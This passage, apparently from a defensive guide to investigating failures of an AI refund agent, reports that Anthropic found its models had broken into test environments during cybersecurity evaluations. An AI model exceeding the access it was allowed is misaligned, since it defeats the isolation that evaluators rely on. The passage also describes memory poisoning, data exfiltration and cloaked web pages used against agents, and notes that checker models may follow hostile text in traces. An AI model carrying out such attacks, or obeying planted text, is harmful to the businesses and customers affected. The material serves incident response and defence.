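Waiting doesn't seem to weaken such attacks. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 51% to 61% of the time, with up to eight sessions between planting the memory and using it. The researchers' defence records the origin of each memory when the agent writes it, and blocks consequential actions that rely on a value from an untrusted source unless something has raised that value's trust level. With this defence, none of the attacks succeeded. It also blocked all 1,152 attempts when the researchers reproduced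 four published attacks on eight models. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without the defence.

Judging a memory by its content worked less well. One of the four attacks, which sends private data to an outside address, succeeded 78.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 43.8% of the time when a model judged the content. A defence that looked for conflicts with known values made no difference, because the attacker's address didn't conflict with any of them.

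Detecting poisoning from the pattern of memory operations alone also looks difficult. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tried this and ended with what its subtitle calls "a falsified standalone detector". According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks, and saving and retrieving memories more freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison.

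Suppose the refund agent kept notes, and the shop saved a copy of them after each of 400 runs. Once a removal test shows that a note causes wrong refunds, the engineer can search for the first copy that contains it. If the note stayed in memory after the agent wrote it, she needs at most nine checks, because each one halves the range. She doesn't need to repeat any runs, since a note is either in a copy or not. The search is harder if the memory system merges or rewrites notes, because the harmful sentence may have developed over several sessions. She would then have to trace each version back to the text it came from.

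### How an attacker can defeat the earlier tests

The formulas for failure rates assume that one run doesn't affect the next. An attack can break this assumption, because an attacker who sees one wording fail can try another, and a poisoned note can affect every later run that retrieves it. An attacker may also pause when an investigation begins. The 75 successful runs would be good evidence that an ordinary repair had worked, but in this case they show only that the attack wasn't working at the time.

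A web page that gave the agent malicious text can give the investigator harmless text, because her browser and network address differ from the agent's and she visits at a different time. Finding nothing suspicious on the live page is therefore only weak evidence that the agent read nothing suspicious. The recorded copy of what the agent read is much better evidence.

Delta debugging can miss a second copy of a harmful text, and an attacker can exploit this by putting the same false rule on several pages. Trace readers and model-based checkers are also language models, so they may follow hostile text in the trace they examine. The investigator should give them no tools and have a person check their conclusions.

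A rerun might pay out money again, send private data to the same outsider, or write another false note into memory. Even requesting the live page may alert the attacker.

### Preserve, isolate, replay

A possible attack therefore changes the order of work. The engineer's first impulse may be to correct the page and rerun the ticket, but that would overwrite evidence and risk a second wrong payment. She should do the following instead:

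1. **Preserve the evidence.** She pauses the affected payments and copies the traces, the page as the agent received it, the memory, the edit history and the access logs. She stores the copies where the accounts under suspicion can't change them, and records who handles them. She also computes a hash of each file, a short code that would reveal any later change.
2. **Isolate the tools.** She connects the agent to simulated payment and email tools and a separate copy of its memory, and blocks access to the internet. She checks the isolation with a harmless request before running anything suspicious.
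3. **Replay from recorded content.** She gives the agent the stored page, and then a neutral one, as in the earlier removal test. If the agent asks for a page that nobody recorded, the system stops and reports the request.

Old records can reveal incidents nobody noticed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company found three break-ins by its models when it reviewed stored transcripts, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July 2026. Those cases are also a good reason to check that a test environment is really isolated.

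### Acting before the answer is certain

If investigators call an honest mistake an attack, an employee can lose their job or a customer their account, and the real fault may remain in place. An attacker who goes undetected can try again, perhaps through another page or a different agent.

If wrongly acting costs F, missing an attack costs M, and p is the probability of an attack, acting is cheaper on average when

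p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed attack would cost the shop $5,000. Taking an honest page offline costs perhaps $50 in staff time, so taking the page down is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. Wrongly accusing an employee might cost $50,000, which raises the threshold for an accusation to about 91%. Once the page is offline, waiting for more evidence is less dangerous, so that threshold should be even higher.

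An automatic detector's result would rarely be enough by itself to accuse someone of planting a page. Suppose 2% of misleading pages are planted, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of those that are misleading by accident. Only about 28% of the flagged pages would then be planted.

### Who wrote the refund page

The engineer copies the page and its records, takes it offline and looks into its history.

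| Question | What would suggest an attack | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | An outsider or an unfamiliar account | A support employee wrote it as guidance for colleagues |
| When? | Shortly before the failures began | Three years earlier, when the rule was still in force |
| Who could edit it? | Someone with no need for access, or a stolen account | Six employees, none of whom had changed it since |
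| Who gained? | A few customers with something in common | 13 overpaid customers with no shared address or bank account |
| Do the failures serve one goal? | The errors mostly favour the same people | The agent also underpaid 19 customers |

The last two rows come from the 32 failed runs in which the agent applied the old rule, which deducted a flat fee from each refund. The current rule deducts a percentage, so the agent refunded too little on cheap orders and too much on expensive ones. A thief would be unlikely to want that result. All 80 recorded copies of the page are also identical, so the site didn't show the agent different versions.

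A genuine page can still be part of an attack if someone deliberately restores it to the search index, the list of pages that the agent's search tool can find. The engineer therefore checks the index. The shop had removed the page from it when the rule changed. On the night before the second week, a scheduled rebuild failed to apply the list of retired pages and restored this one, along with 60 others on subjects such as parking and holiday shifts. An attacker interested in refunds would have had no reason to restore the others.

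The edit history, the index log and an old backup are in separate systems, and they agree. Someone with enough access could still have forged them all, but the engineer concludes that an indexing error caused the rise. The shop corrects the rebuild to exclude retired pages. Over the next 400 runs, the agent fails 17 times, or 4.3% (Wilson interval 2.7% to 6.7%), which is close to the first week's rate.
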